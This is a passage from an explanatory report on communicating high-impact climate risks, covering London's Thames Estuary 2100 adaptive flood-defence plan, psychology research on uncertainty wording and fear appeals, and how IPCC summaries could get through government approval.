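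To set the trigger for the next step, planners need to know the sea-level rise at which the present measure fails, how long a replacement takes to build, and how fast the sea is rising. For London, the limit is 2.5 metres, and planning and building take 30 years. In AR6's models without ice cliffs, the median sea level under very high emissions rises by about 1.1 centimetres a year between 2100 and 2150. That is 0.33 metres in 30 years, so the city could wait until the sea had risen by about 2.2 metres. In the ice-cliff model, the rise averages 5 centimetres a year, or 1.5 metres in 30 years, so the city would have to start at 1 metre. Planners who don't know which model is right have to use the earlier trigger, or watch for signs, such as the break-up of ice shelves, that would appear early enough for them to act.

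The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is the best-known working example. England's Environment Agency, which manages flood defences, adopted it in 2012 to protect London and the towns downstream. The agency planned for about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 and checked that its options could be extended to handle a 2.7-metre rise in peak water levels. It chose early steps that made sense in either case, such as maintaining walls and reserving land for higher walls, and postponed choosing a successor to the Thames Barrier. The agency monitors sea level, barrier closures, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and reviews the plan about every ten years.

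The agency updated the plan in 2023 after the first full review. It moved the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It kept the timetable for the barrier itself, under which the government chooses by 2040 how to replace or upgrade it and has the new or upgraded barrier working by 2070. These dates come well before the sea could rise by 2.5 metres because the barrier has other limits. If it closed more than about 50 times a year, engineers would have too little time to maintain it.

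The plan has therefore passed one test, since monitoring changed a deadline without anyone having to agree on the probability of Antarctic collapse. The harder test will come in 2040, when a government has to commit billions of pounds to a structure that will last into the next century. In Stott and colleagues' worst case, which relies on the ice-cliff model, sea-level rise exceeds 5 metres by 2150, the suggested limit for any flood defence of London. Newer work has made such a fast rise look less likely, but if it happened, no barrier would be enough, and the next step on the pathway would be to move people.

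Pathways also suit some dangers and places more than others. They work when a hazard grows slowly enough to track and builders can add to existing structures. They suit an AMOC collapse less well, because it would give northern farmers a different climate and early-warning signals can't reliably predict when it would happen. Participants in Paris added that developing countries often lack "no-regrets" measures, and that adaptation there can mean accepting hardship now for a benefit later.

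### How people react to uncertain warnings

Psychologists have tested several of the choices that authors face. The most relevant recent paper, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British adults read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups took the probability to be around 20 per cent, but 48 per cent of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist speaking disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22 per cent of those who read "a small possibility".

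When participants looked at a graph of model results and were asked which amount of sea-level rise was "unlikely", 60 per cent chose an amount that none of the models had produced. Only 11 per cent did so when the phrase was "a small possibility". This is a problem for the IPCC's likelihood scale, because IPCC authors use "unlikely" for outcomes that the evidence does support.

The effect weakened when the outcome was more extreme than participants had expected, as the outcomes discussed here often are. In an experiment with 802 people, the wording made no difference to how concerned they felt. Stating the probability as 10–33 per cent worked about as well as calling it "a small probability", so when a numerical probability is available, printing it is a safe remedy.

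*Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) found that people see wide intervals as less certain, although a wide interval is more likely to contain the true value. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested different versions of a sea-level forecast on a representative sample of Americans. People trusted scientists more when the forecast included both a best and a worst case, but not when it included only the worst case. The increase in trust disappeared when the forecast also included a statement that storm surges made the full extent of the damage impossible to predict.

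That last finding is awkward for AR6's format, since "cannot be ruled out" is an admission of just this kind. The finding favours printing a low and a high figure together, as AR6 did in its sea-level tables, over giving only a worst case in a sentence, but it doesn't justify hiding the uncertainty.

Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also damage cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of players contribute money to avoid a shared loss. When players knew how much was needed, groups nearly always avoided the loss, even if they were unsure how large it would be. When the required amount was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. A laboratory game is very different from a climate summit, but the result suggests that governments may respond better to an agreed target than to an uncertain estimate of a tipping point.

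The evidence on frightening messages is more favourable than their critics assume. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers on a wide range of topics, with about 27,000 participants in total. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, of about 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and the team found no circumstances in which they backfired.

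Climate messages may work differently, because one person can't remove the danger. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message increased willingness to share climate information the most, by 12 per cent, but it reduced the effort people put into a task that paid for tree planting. A 2023 meta-analysis by Geiger, Dwyer and Swim found that hopeful people tend to be more engaged with climate change, though acting might be what makes them hopeful.

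Nearly all of these participants were members of the public. Officials who manage flood defences have more time, more training and a duty to act, so the results may not apply to the IPCC's main readers.

### Testing the Paris workshop's advice

At the Paris workshop, Sue Escott led sessions on how to present high-impact events. Her summary of the sessions cites no studies. The table compares its main points with the research above.

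| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Speak of a "very small chance" instead of a "low likelihood" | Good for perceived agreement among scientists, mixed for concern |
| Pair every risk with something people can do | Good, from the meta-analysis of fear appeals |
| Avoid abstract, catastrophic "doomsday" narratives | Mixed: gloom increased sharing but reduced effort |
| Be open about uncertainty | Partial: a range with two ends raised trust, an open-ended admission cancelled the gain |
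| Start from what people have already experienced | Some: making climate change feel closer slightly strengthened belief in the 2024 study |
| Move away from the notion of thresholds | None presented, and the cooperation game cuts both ways |
| Appear united, and repeat agreed messages for years | None presented |

The advice on thresholds need not conflict with Sharpe's proposal, because they concern different kinds of threshold. Escott was worried about tipping thresholds, which audiences misunderstand because the consequences may arrive a century after the threshold is crossed. Sharpe's proposal concerns thresholds that are easy to picture, such as water coming over a city's wall.

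She also told participants that deep uncertainty is "impossibly challenging" for policymakers and can lead to paralysis. The Thames plan is a counterexample, at least where officials have a procedure for deciding what to do next. Her summary lists "How likely are they to happen?" among the big unanswered questions, and none of her advice there answers it.

### Getting such a summary through approval

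A threshold table would be hard to get through line-by-line approval. Choosing a threshold is a judgement about values, so delegates could argue over whose city appears in the table and why 2.5 metres matters more than 1. Those who called low-likelihood outcomes speculative in 2021 would object to an 85 per cent figure that depends on one ice-cliff model. The compromise would probably be to keep the well-supported columns and drop the disputed ones, which would leave readers with only the milder evidence.

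Kopp and colleagues note that figures and tables get more attention than text, both during drafting and approval and after publication. Delegates will argue over them, but they can't weaken a curve by adding an adjective. A missing figure is also easy to notice, as when AR4 left out the burning embers diagram.

Authors can protect the content in several ways:

- They can publish the full table in the chapter, so that the numbers survive if a shorter version fails in the SPM.
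- They can ask governments which harms they want assessed when the outline is written, before anyone knows the results. A delegation that has asked for a threshold will find it harder to call it irrelevant later. (The deletion of storylines from AR7's WGI outline shows the risk of asking.)
- They can rate the outcome and its consequences separately, so that an objection to one doesn't remove the other.
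- They can name the study behind each figure, which leaves delegates less room to dismiss it as speculation.

Sutton also thinks the IPCC should start with the synthesis report, and so with the questions that decision-makers ask. It now plans that report long after the three volumes that feed into it.

Stott and colleagues want a global risk assessment, produced outside the IPCC, that reports to heads of government. It could come from a council appointed by the UN Secretary-General or from organisations such as the WMO and the International Science Council. The first edition could be quick and incomplete, with updates about every five years. Willing governments could pay for it, so no single delegation could block a sentence. Governments that took no part could ignore the result, which Kemp and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer the IPCC. But IPCC authors could assess the thresholds and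 probabilities that such a council published and bring them into a later SPM.
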